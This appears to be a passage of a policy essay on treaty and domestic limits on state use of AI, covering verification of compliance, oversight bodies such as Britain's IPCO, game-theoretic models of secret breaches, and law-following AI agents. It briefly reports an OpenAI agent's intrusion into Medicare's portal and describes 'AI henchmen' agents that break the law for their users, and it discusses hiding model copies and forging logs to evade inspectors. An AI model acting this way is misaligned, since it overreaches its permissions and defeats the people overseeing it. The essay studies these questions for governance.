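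Bessent's account comes from one side only, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent also gave versions of different strength. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, nobody launches a major operation without a human involved. The weaker version would change almost nothing, since President Trump's order to begin the Iran campaign would have satisfied it for all 38 days, even if an AI agent had chosen every target after the first. It would also do nothing against state misuse, because a leader who sent automated troops into a parliament would count as the human involved.

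Understandings like this sometimes lead to broader agreements. The American-Soviet deal on chemical weapons stocks came before the worldwide ban and helped bring it about. But that deal listed tonnages and dates, so each side could tell what the other had promised. The Shenzhen understanding would need at least a definition of a major military action before it could help in the same way.

### Draft treaties on frontier AI

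No government has proposed a treaty on frontier AI that covers armies, so the available drafts come from researchers and campaigners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published one in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the central promise is that each state will not build a superintelligent system and will stop everyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. A 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil similarly centres on a worldwide ban on developing systems above an agreed amount of computing power.

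Under these drafts, an army's laboratory would face the same cap as a company's. This goes well beyond the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act, which both leave out defence. The drafts treat the two alike because a system that nobody can control would threaten everyone, whoever trained it, and because a military exclusion would move the work into military laboratories. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Armed forces would resist most, because they would have to show outsiders what their chips are doing.

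Neither draft sets a stricter rule for governments. Both restrict the development of more powerful models but put few limits on the use of existing ones, so the domestic intelligence unit could keep using one to compile its list of suspects. A protocol on autonomous weapons would come closer, since only states may lawfully field most such weapons, but it would not cover the intelligence unit either. The governments that signed the Convention against Torture accepted a rule against officials who abuse their power, but nobody has yet proposed an equivalent for AI in treaty negotiations.

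## Checking compliance when the use is secret

Neither the United States nor China can tell whether the other is keeping the understanding they reached in Shenzhen, and most limits on a security service's use of AI would have the same problem. A state's own judges, lawmakers and inspectors can get security clearance and look inside an agency, although they belong to the same political system. Other governments are independent of that system, but agencies will rarely let them in. Premise 3 requires that others can check a state's compliance, and a treaty between rivals probably requires that the rivals themselves can do so.

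### The double black box

The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls the domestic problem a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises her 2025 book, she says the first box is national security decision-making, because it is secret, Congress lacks the staff and expertise to follow it, and courts largely defer to the president. The second is the AI systems themselves, because their users and even their programmers generally cannot follow how they reach a recommendation. A security clearance therefore lets an overseer see what an agency does, but not how its AI system reaches a recommendation.

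Suppose a judge asks a domestic intelligence unit why a particular woman is on its list of suspects. An officer can produce the records that went into the model, and perhaps a paragraph of reasons the model wrote. But those reasons may not be why the model flagged her, and the officer is no better able than the judge to tell whether they are.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that lawmakers may not know that analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which failures to investigate.

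But inspectors could check compliance with many of the duties a treaty might impose without understanding the model. Access settings show whether it could send commands to drones, and test records show whether anyone tested the version now in use. If analysts did spend 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced, a log of approval times would show that. The model's opacity matters more for duties about the quality of its judgements, such as a rule against bias, but even then inspectors can run test cases through it.

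### What cleared overseers can see

Inspectors and auditors depend on records of who asked the model for what, which version answered, what it had access to, and who approved the result. If an agency kept no such records, they would have nothing to search. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agent's intrusion into Medicare's portal only by searching such records weeks later.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance, sees mainly what the government files and usually hears only the government's side. Deeks expects the court to ask about a model's training data and error rates when the government applies to watch an individual, but Patel doubts it would do so unless Congress required the disclosure. The court doesn't approve individual targets under Section 702, a programme for surveillance of foreigners abroad that had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024.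 It does review the programme's rules periodically, and Patel suggests it could examine the use of AI at the same time.

Congress has also required the executive to consider releasing the court's important opinions. The public has learned from the published versions, which are often partly redacted, how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel takes this as a sign that governments could disclose more about secret AI than people commonly assume.

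Lawmakers learn most when a statute requires the executive to report to them. Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the one for covert action, with reports to Congress like those that presidents must send within 48 hours of certain military deployments. Patel objects that such reporting depends on separate, identifiable actions, while a system that supports commanders may run in the background all day. The executive could instead report changes, such as a new model, a new source of data, or permission for an agent to act without approval. Somebody in the legislature would still have to understand the reports, and Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise.

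Whistleblowers can reveal things that no log contains, such as a spoken instruction to rerun the list until a certain name appears on it. They need someone with security clearance to report to, and protection after they report. In Britain, people can give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence.

All of these overseers would need technical help. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, points out that the public can't independently assess whether the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal are working, because the deployment is classified. He proposes review bodies whose technical staff have security clearance and the authority to test the safeguards. These bodies would do more than read the contract, and their checks would cover the classified networks that suppliers can't see into.

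### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how about 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies MI5, SIS (MI6) and GCHQ, use interception, informers and other covert powers. Other judges on his staff must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. His office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections that year, and 363,656 warrants and authorisations across all the powers.

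In 2024 the commissioner's office, IPCO, said it would oversee AI tools that help officials apply to use a covert power, carry out the authorised activity, analyse the data it produces, or manage how that data is kept, shared and deleted. These include off-the-shelf products and AI features inside ordinary software. In Britain, the domestic intelligence unit therefore couldn't avoid inspection by using a commercial chatbot on intercepted messages.

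Members of the Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of outside experts who advise the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), joined inspections at all three intelligence agencies in 2024. The panel also wrote IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions for authorities to ask when they design, develop and operate a model and use its results. The questions help an official decide whether a model is the right tool for a job, but they don't replace the legal test of proportionality. IPCO's inspectors now use the framework to identify cases within their remit. IPCO says that the questions are not its policy and that the panel's advice cannot constrain the judges.

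The system's strengths are that its inspectors enter the agencies and see secret material, and that a judge outside the agency can refuse a warrant. But the annual report's chapter on technology describes how IPCO will examine AI and reports no findings about any particular system, so the public can't yet tell whether the method works. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* says that British agencies process data with AI almost entirely in secret, and that the government keeps exempting them from its rules. Privacy International also sees serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, which IPCO enforces.

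Even a well-established overseer depends on the government's cooperation. In 2023 Britain's foreign secretary refused the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024. The Home Office, which is responsible for MI5, sets the budget of the commissioner's office (IPCO). It cut the 2025/26 allocation by about 4% to £15.31 million, although applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when) had risen by 31.5% since 2020. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

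IPCO's remit is also limited to covert powers. An inspector could ask how the defence ministry used intercepted calls, but would have no reason to examine an AI agent that sends orders to units. A state that wanted to apply the British model to its armed forces would need a second body, or a much wider remit for the first.

### What other states can observe

IPCO's report would give a Chinese official little evidence of British compliance, because it shows only that a judge appointed by the British prime minister is broadly satisfied. Allies may learn more, and Deeks counts them among the possible checks on an agency because they often see which tools it uses in joint operations and can threaten to withhold cooperation.

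Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how two rival governments could check each other without that kind of access. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty on superintelligence. They assume that governments badly want an agreement, but that a well-resourced state may still try to cheat. They focus on AI chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, because tracking chips is easier than finding hidden data centres.

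| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips leaving a declared data centre | The state must let inspectors in |
| Chips report their own location | Smuggled or relocated chips | A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Data centres account for their chip-hours, and inspectors re-run a sample of the work | A large training run among ordinary tasks | Both sides must trust the computers that do the re-running |
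| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Groups that join up for one training run | Ordinary use of a model continues unhindered |
| Tests inside a secure part of a chip | A state that submits one model for testing and deploys another | Present chips may not resist a hostile intelligence service |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost any breach | Somebody who knows has to speak |

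Training is easier to observe than use because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore limit connections so that groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limits would make large training runs inefficient, but they would not stop the domestic intelligence unit from using a model to compile its list.

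A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. If a chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run at the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations occupies 10,000 chips for about 12 days. Now suppose the unit gives a finished model 7,500 words of records on each of a million people, or about 10,000 tokens per person (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). At 10^12 operations per token, the job takes 10^22 operations, a thousandth as many as the training run, and 100 of the same chips would finish it in 28 hours.

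Better accounting wouldn't close a gap that large. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by type of work and open the logs to audit, so outsiders could tell whether a promised slowdown was happening. They estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is precise enough to catch a company that secretly put half its chips back into research. But 6% of 10,000 chips is 600, six times as many as the unit needed.

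Finished models are also easy to copy, because the weights of even a very large one fit on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart write that monitoring a model in use requires knowing about every copy. They see promise in securing the weights so that they never leave a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. This might suit a company that serves its customers from a few large sites, but a defence ministry that puts its own copy on a closed network takes the weights outside the monitored data centre.

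Compliance is harder still to check for weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, gives a fairly optimistic assessment of data centres, where special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified facility could confirm claims without revealing the underlying data. It predicts severe political challenges for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. Drones at the front are harder to inspect than servers because they move around, and armies will not hand them over during a war.

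Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, given enough political will, because physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. But most of the methods they describe need years of research before they are ready. American, Chinese and other researchers have since worked on the problem together, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

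### Managed access

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face a similar conflict, because a military base or a chemical plant has plenty of secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's solution is managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the host hides everything else. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory. The host must then let the inspectors in, but it may do several things to protect itself:

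- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- have the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them

If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item isn't evidence of a breach.

This could work for some AI duties. The inspectors might pick a week at random and have software approved by both sides search the ministry's logs from that week. The software would report only whether the AI agent had sent any order without an officer's approval, much as a chemical test reports only whether a nerve agent is present. Nobody from abroad would read the orders.

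The analogy with chemical weapons inspections fails in an important respect, because chemical samples are difficult to forge, while the inspected state writes its own AI logs. A nerve agent leaves traces in soil and on walls that the host may not be able to remove in time. A ministry could keep a second copy of an AI agent on another network and show inspectors the clean one. For managed access to work, the logs would have to come from hardware that the ministry couldn't alter, and inspectors would need confidence that no other copy existed. Experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention is also limited, because although inspectors routinely visit declared chemical sites, no party appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

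Foreign inspectors have even less chance of seeing the domestic intelligence unit's work. The unit would have good reason to refuse them, because the list may include their own country's agents. Managed access could hardly hide the names and still show whether the unit had chosen those people lawfully. Domestic judges are the only realistic check on this kind of use.

### Which duties are easiest to check

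The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how organisations develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their claim is most convincing for steps such as a test or a sign-off, which produce a result or a document that an auditor can examine. An agency's later use of the model may not produce anything an auditor can examine.

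The wording of a duty matters too. Shih and colleagues stress the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. An inspector with access to the system could check the claim "The agent cannot send an order to a unit without an officer's digital key," but "People remain in control of major military decisions" is too broad to check.

The table runs from the easiest duty to check to the hardest.

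| Duty | Can the state's own cleared overseers check it? | Can other states check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the national rules on state use | Yes | Yes |
| Test systems before deployment | Yes, from records and repeat tests | Yes for declared systems, once secure testing is ready |
| Report which systems exist | Mostly, from contracts, budgets and staff | Partly, through leaks, suppliers and intelligence |
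| Notify incidents | Yes, if someone keeps and searches the logs | Only if the effects cross a border or somebody talks |
| Refrain from a forbidden use | Partly, from logs and interviews | Rarely, unless the use has visible results |

Anyone can check whether a state has published its rules, though not whether it also has secret ones. Governments resist even publishing their rules. For example, the US government now tests companies' new models before release, through a group that the National Security Agency leads. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the White House intends to keep the testing framework secret.

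A duty to test is easier to verify than a duty to report, because a state can more easily prove that it tested a model than that its list of models is complete. If a government declares a model, it can let a rival's software evaluate the model inside a secure chip and confirm that the deployed version is the same. But a government could avoid testing an agent by not declaring it, so the value of the testing duty depends on the reporting duty.

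Hugging Face noticed its intruders itself, but Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. In September 2026, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). It would be useful mainly when the state at fault wants the other side to know, and neither side could easily prove that the other had kept an incident quiet.

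A ban on a particular use is the hardest duty to check. Some violations are easier to detect than others, but even if people noticed machines sealing off a parliament within minutes, checking would come too late. A limit on what a model can access is easier to check, because an inspector can confirm that an office assistant has no connection to a weapons network without monitoring everything it does. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current models after a few years' research. An inspector could test for such refusals, but the owner could retrain the model after the inspector left.

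The duties that are easiest to check would do the least to prevent state misuse. A government could publish excellent rules, test every declared system and still use AI to compile a list of opponents to arrest.

### What nobody can check

No available method would let another state find a copied model on a disconnected server, or a small model an agency had trained on a few hundred chips. Even an inspector with security clearance and every log can't always tell whether an officer considered a model's recommendation or merely signed it, although the time taken to approve it is some evidence.

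The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, so it is a clear test of what a treaty can do when compliance can't be checked. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Western governments had suspicions for years but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. The ban didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it gave the defector a clear breach to report and left the Russian government unable to defend the programme. Today no state openly claims a right to such weapons.

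A ban on using AI to persecute political opponents could work in a similar way. A whistleblower in the intelligence unit would have a specific breach to report, where now she might have only a disagreement with policy. A court would have a standard to apply years later, when the records come out, as the counterintelligence commander's memo did in Seoul. Suppliers could cite the ban when they refuse a contract.

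These benefits depend on people who are willing to use the rule, so they are smallest in the states where abuse is most likely. A state must also be able to keep the rule without serious harm to itself when others break it. Britain loses nothing by refusing to persecute its opposition, even if Russia persecutes its own. But an army that obeyed a ban on letting AI agents choose targets could lose battles to one that only pretended to obey it.

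## Objections from rivalry, state capacity and democratic authority

Critics of premise 4 think tighter duties on governments would do too much harm, given rivalry between states, slower public services and the loss of democratic choice. Some would prefer the same rule for governments and private users, based on what an AI system can do rather than who runs it.

### A rival that cheats

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank. They argue that China wants it because China is behind in AI models and the chips to run them, and would benefit if everyone else slowed down, and because China "intends to cheat". In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that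 nobody obeyed it in China. They add that a state that complies learns less about the forbidden weapons than one that secretly keeps building them. They call verification "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference.

The essay is mainly about limits on how capable AI becomes, but its argument applies at least as strongly to limits on government use, because outsiders can detect a large training run more easily than a secret use of AI.

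Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, view the history more favorably, crediting arms control with reducing catastrophic risks between enemies. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. But they concede that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. They think it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments may have to start by only sharing information.

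### A small model of a secret breach

Suppose two states have agreed not to use AI in some way, and one is considering a secret breach. In this invented example, the breach is worth 3 points whether or not it is detected. If the other state detects it, the cheat loses 10 points, because the other state resumes the forbidden use and allies share less intelligence. With a chance of detection p, a breach brings 3 − 10p points on average, which falls below zero once p exceeds 30%. The threshold is always the gain divided by the loss.

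| Situation | Gain | Loss if caught | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| The forbidden use is worth more in war | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| The other side barely responds | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| The breach wins the war | 12 | 10 | No level is high enough |
| The breach hardly helps against the rival | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |

Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, which resembles the case where the other side barely responds. They write that the other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to act on them. Better inspectors would have made little difference. An AI treaty would need a response that governments would carry out and that a potential cheat would expect.

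Cheating on a ban on AI agents that choose targets would probably bring a large gain with a low chance of detection, so the rivalry objection is correct about that ban. A ban on using AI to persecute political opponents is closer to the last row, though a leader who gains from persecution at home may still cheat. Governments might comply with some duties even if no one could detect violations. An army that tests its AI agents and keeps logs the agents can't alter is less likely to lose control of them, so skipping those steps would often hurt the army itself, unless saving a few weeks mattered more.

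The model so far covers only the decision to cheat, but an honest state must also decide whether to join. Suppose it gains 2 points if both sides keep the promise, loses 8 if the rival cheats undetected, and breaks even if it catches the rival in time. If the chance of detecting cheating is 40%, the state gains on average by joining only if the chance that the rival cheats is below about 29%. If the rival has a 90% chance of cheating, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97%.

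A lot depends on whether China would cheat on a treaty regardless or only when it expected to gain. Dodge and Hochberg seem to believe both. They say that China intends to cheat, but also that it will take part only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage. Leaders who calculate like that can be deterred by increasing what they would lose by cheating, or by choosing limits they would gain little from breaking.

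Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a fuller version of this game for two countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Each country receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught, and 1.0 if both race. Undetected cheating therefore adds 0.7, and getting caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wants protection against cheating as well as deterrence needs much better monitoring.

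Neither country will also pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Doubling the cost of monitoring in Gan's example rules out a deal from the start. Monitors must also detect cheating while there is still time to respond. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. By month 19, the agreement is no longer worth its cost. Rivals that are closer to equal have even less time to respond. Deterring a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring.

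Gan's values are illustrative and describe a pause in development. Limits on use could leave far less time, because a ministry might give an existing agent new permissions in an afternoon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building treaty limits into AI chips, suggests looking for the agreement under which defecting first least improves a state's chance of winning the race. By that standard, a requirement to keep reliable logs suits a treaty better than a ban on a decisive weapon.

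### When restraint helps the stronger side

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should use its lead to deny China chips, software and talent as broadly as possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, worry about how other governments will react to that lead. If a rival believed that American AI would soon let Washington threaten its survival, it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could lower the risk of such an attack by showing that it would not use AI this way. Some may object that this makes concessions to adversaries, but Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit by avoiding a terrible war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win.

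Patell and Guest admit that it is hard to make such a promise credible. Consequences that look serious today may seem trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power, and a new president may not share the old one's intentions. Spending money to show goodwill doesn't help much, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same money to buy time. A deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word works better in theory, but it would have to be enormous. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, but a determined government could later rewrite those documents.

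Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, where a rival isn't sure that AI can bring such power or that the United States would abuse it. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. That reassurance would do little for the people on the domestic intelligence unit's list, because the promise concerns other countries' survival. Patell and Guest claim only that governments should weigh restraint against their other options, not that it is the best one.

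Governments can accept restraint and still compete. In the week that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military action, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. The agreement is vague, but it shows that the two governments can discuss a limit on military AI while they compete.

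### The cost of slower adoption

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute argues that slow adoption is itself a danger, because a government that fails to adopt AI will fall behind private companies and foreign adversaries, which would weaken national security and public trust. Federal pay is capped at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Pentagon budget rules sort spending into research, procurement and maintenance, although AI software involves all three at once. Secure computing for classified work is also scarce.

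Limits on use cause few of these problems. Mahmood also reports that some agencies delay or abandon AI agents because they lack clear guidance on running them securely. He wants the US standards agency to write that guidance, with lighter requirements for office work than for intelligence or defence. If he is right, a clear common rule could speed up adoption in some agencies.

The gains from office AI look real but moderate. British officials who tried Microsoft's Copilot on everyday tasks reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on an AI assistant trial, 82% of users wouldn't want to go back to working without one, while 17% noticed no clear time saving. Government programmers saved 56 minutes a day with coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*,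 which also reports a warning that people may have overestimated their savings. Walsh and Nugent (2025) avoided that problem at Ireland's central bank by comparing staff who used AI with a control group. Staff with AI wrote 17% better answers about documents and finished 34% faster, but did 12% worse on a data task. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loss on data may well have disappeared.

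Larger claims are harder to support. The House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Rewiring the state* (2026), lists a "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" from digitisation as an example of hype. By comparison, the efficiencies that British departments reported for 2025–26 from all sources came to £9.2 billion, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). The government also can't publish what its departments spend on digital transformation each year, as UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) explains, so nobody can calculate the net gain.

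The loss from a treaty is only the part of the gain that it prevents. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day. If a testing requirement delayed a tool like Copilot by three months, an office would have a one-time loss of about 1.5% of a year's staff time. Delay does more harm where people are waiting for a benefit payment, but a bad tool can hurt the same people for years. Amsterdam avoided that by testing its welfare fraud tool and dropping it.

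The evidence on defence is thinner and the stakes are higher. The army exercise with the Maven system suggests a very large gain, but no public evidence shows how much of it a duty such as human approval would remove. Emil Michael of the Pentagon gave the best example against human approval in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), when he asked what options a base has if a drone swarm is approaching and people can't react fast enough. Requiring an officer to approve every shot would get soldiers killed in that situation, which is a good reason to treat shooting down incoming drones differently from choosing which people to attack. It is less clear that an agent planning a campaign over several days needs the same freedom.

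### Elected governments, companies and foreign bodies

Michael's main complaint about Anthropic's two contract limits, reported in Breaking Defense, was that it is "not democratic" for a company to add policies of its own. Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, he said. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

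Michael's complaint is fair about companies, but it doesn't apply to limits that a legislature has approved. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri agrees that one chief executive shouldn't settle whether AI picks bombing targets, and concludes that the question belongs to "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". He notes that Anthropic's published principles require Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but that the company doesn't necessarily train its military models on them. Companies are also a poor substitute for voters. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model, and only about half of the result overlapped with its own. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro 2026) argues that Congress should set the limits. A treaty ratified by the US Senate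 would meet Michael's test, since elected politicians would have adopted it in public.

A treaty could still shift power to companies by accident. If it stopped the domestic intelligence unit from profiling people but let a data company do it, the company would have an ability that voters had denied their own government. Counting contractors as part of the state would stop the company from profiling people for the government, but only a rule for companies would stop it from selling profiles to other private customers.

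Other critics object that international bodies are undemocratic. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik 2009) quotes the law professor Jed Rubenfeld, who calls them "bureaucratic, diplomatic, technocratic—everything but democratic". It also cites Jeremy Rabkin, who argues that these bodies lack legitimacy because elites set their agendas and voters never clearly delegated power to them. An AI inspectorate could easily fit that description, since its staff would be specialists from many countries, working partly in secret, and voters who disliked their findings could not vote them out.

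Keohane and colleagues answer that a democracy uses its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, and gets some influence over other states' behaviour in return. Critics also tend to compare international bodies with an idealised parliament and to treat democracy as popular participation alone. Constitutions already protect some matters, such as minority rights, from simple majorities, and treaties can do the same.

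Their answer fits secret uses of AI particularly well. Voters can't judge an intelligence unit's list if they don't know it exists, so the unit is accountable to them mostly in theory. An elected government may also act against democracy, as South Korea's president did when he sent troops to the National Assembly. A promise that made such an order harder to carry out would have protected what voters had chosen.

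In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) object that international organisations are so political that they can harm democracies, and are unlikely to improve how democracies make decisions. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik respond, also in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, that Gartzke and Naoi confuse participation with representation. Limiting participation can make a system more representative, for example by holding back special interests. That may be true of a court that protects a minority, but Gartzke and Naoi have a point about bodies where governments bargain. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any one government could block what most others wanted. A body that could also add new duties by majority vote would be more troubling, because it could bind a country's army to limits that the country's parliament had not ratified.

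The democratic objection has little force for states without competitive elections. Keohane and colleagues themselves regard periodic elections for lawmakers as essential to democracy. A government that voters can't remove can't plausibly claim that a treaty overrides its people's choice. It can still object to outside interference on grounds of sovereignty, but it exercises that sovereignty when it freely signs a treaty.

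A treaty also helps people in those states least, because they have no independent judge or parliament to hold the government to it. Democracies would then carry most of the burden, as Dodge and Hochberg predict. That would be a serious problem for limits on weapons, but a much smaller one for a promise not to persecute opponents.

### An equal rule instead

Some proposals would bind governments and private actors alike, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does for training. An equal rule for AI agents could depend on what an agent can access, which suits most risks of losing control. Nobody would have to decide whether a supplier counted as part of the state, and a government couldn't escape a duty by moving work to a private firm.

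Governments and private actors may not comply equally with the same rules, though. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under the same US environmental laws. The data covered over 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit serious violations. When they did, they were 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones. Konisky explains that public bodies must often go through a political process to fund improvements, and that regulators may sympathise with them.

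The gap isn't always large. For example, public power plants and hospitals were only 1% less likely than private ones to face some punitive sanction. Earnhart and Jacobson also suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that non-financial motives may make facility managers respond more strongly to regulators. And a water utility is very different from an intelligence agency. But if regulators go easier on public hospitals, they would probably find it even harder to confront an agency that controls its own secrets.

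Equal penalties affect a bank and an intelligence unit differently, as the calculation in the model of a secret breach shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same calculation to a company under India's data protection law. Complying costs a hypothetical 100 million rupees a year. A breach risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and 1 billion in lost reputation, so the company complies if the chance of a breach that regulators detect and punish exceeds about 3%. The bank would face roughly the same choice.

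If the domestic intelligence unit had the same duty and the same cost, the threshold would rise to 10%, because a fine would only move money between public accounts and so doesn't count. If only a closed committee learned of the breach, and the lost reputation was worth 200 million rupees, the threshold would rise to 50%. Detection would also be less likely than at the bank, because the regulator's inspectors may not have security clearance.

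| Equal duty | At the bank | At the domestic intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for the regulator | The financial regulator can read them | Inspectors need clearance, which the government controls |
| Let people contest a decision | A customer notices a closed account and can complain | People on the list don't know they are on it |
| Pay a fine for a breach | The owners lose money | The state pays itself |

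The unit therefore needs stricter terms than the bank to be under about as much control. Those terms could mainly cover who checks the unit and who answers for a breach, and leave the standard of conduct the same. The power to arrest is different because the bank doesn't have it. A ban on using AI to choose political opponents for arrest could be worded to apply to everyone, but in practice it would bind only the state.

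A stricter rule for the state alone would leave a gap, because banks already do some of the state's screening. A government under tight limits could require them to screen for more and hand over the results. To prevent that, the stricter rule would have to cover what the state orders private companies to do. A rule that applies equally to governments and companies would still have to cover the screening banks do for themselves.

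## What a tighter duty could require, tested on four cases

A treaty that binds governments more tightly than private users has to state what governments must do. Some proposals build the limit into the AI system, so that it refuses certain orders. Others let a parliament or an inspector stop a use or examine it. The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on the good faith of the government they limit.

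### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A law-following AI agent carries out its user's orders but refuses to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their user. In a government, law-following agents would restore part of the check lost when software replaces soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of agents at a tax authority that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so.

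O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want a firm rule where AI agents exercise a government's most coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They take no strong position on private users, because the police and the civil courts can deal with a company afterwards. Governments and their officials are often immune from lawsuits, which is a good argument for binding states more tightly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) that participants disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would keep companies' agents within the law, but few disputed that it would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

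The agents would have to obey only certain laws. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about core criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others, but they leave the exact list open. An army's agents would also have to obey the law of war.

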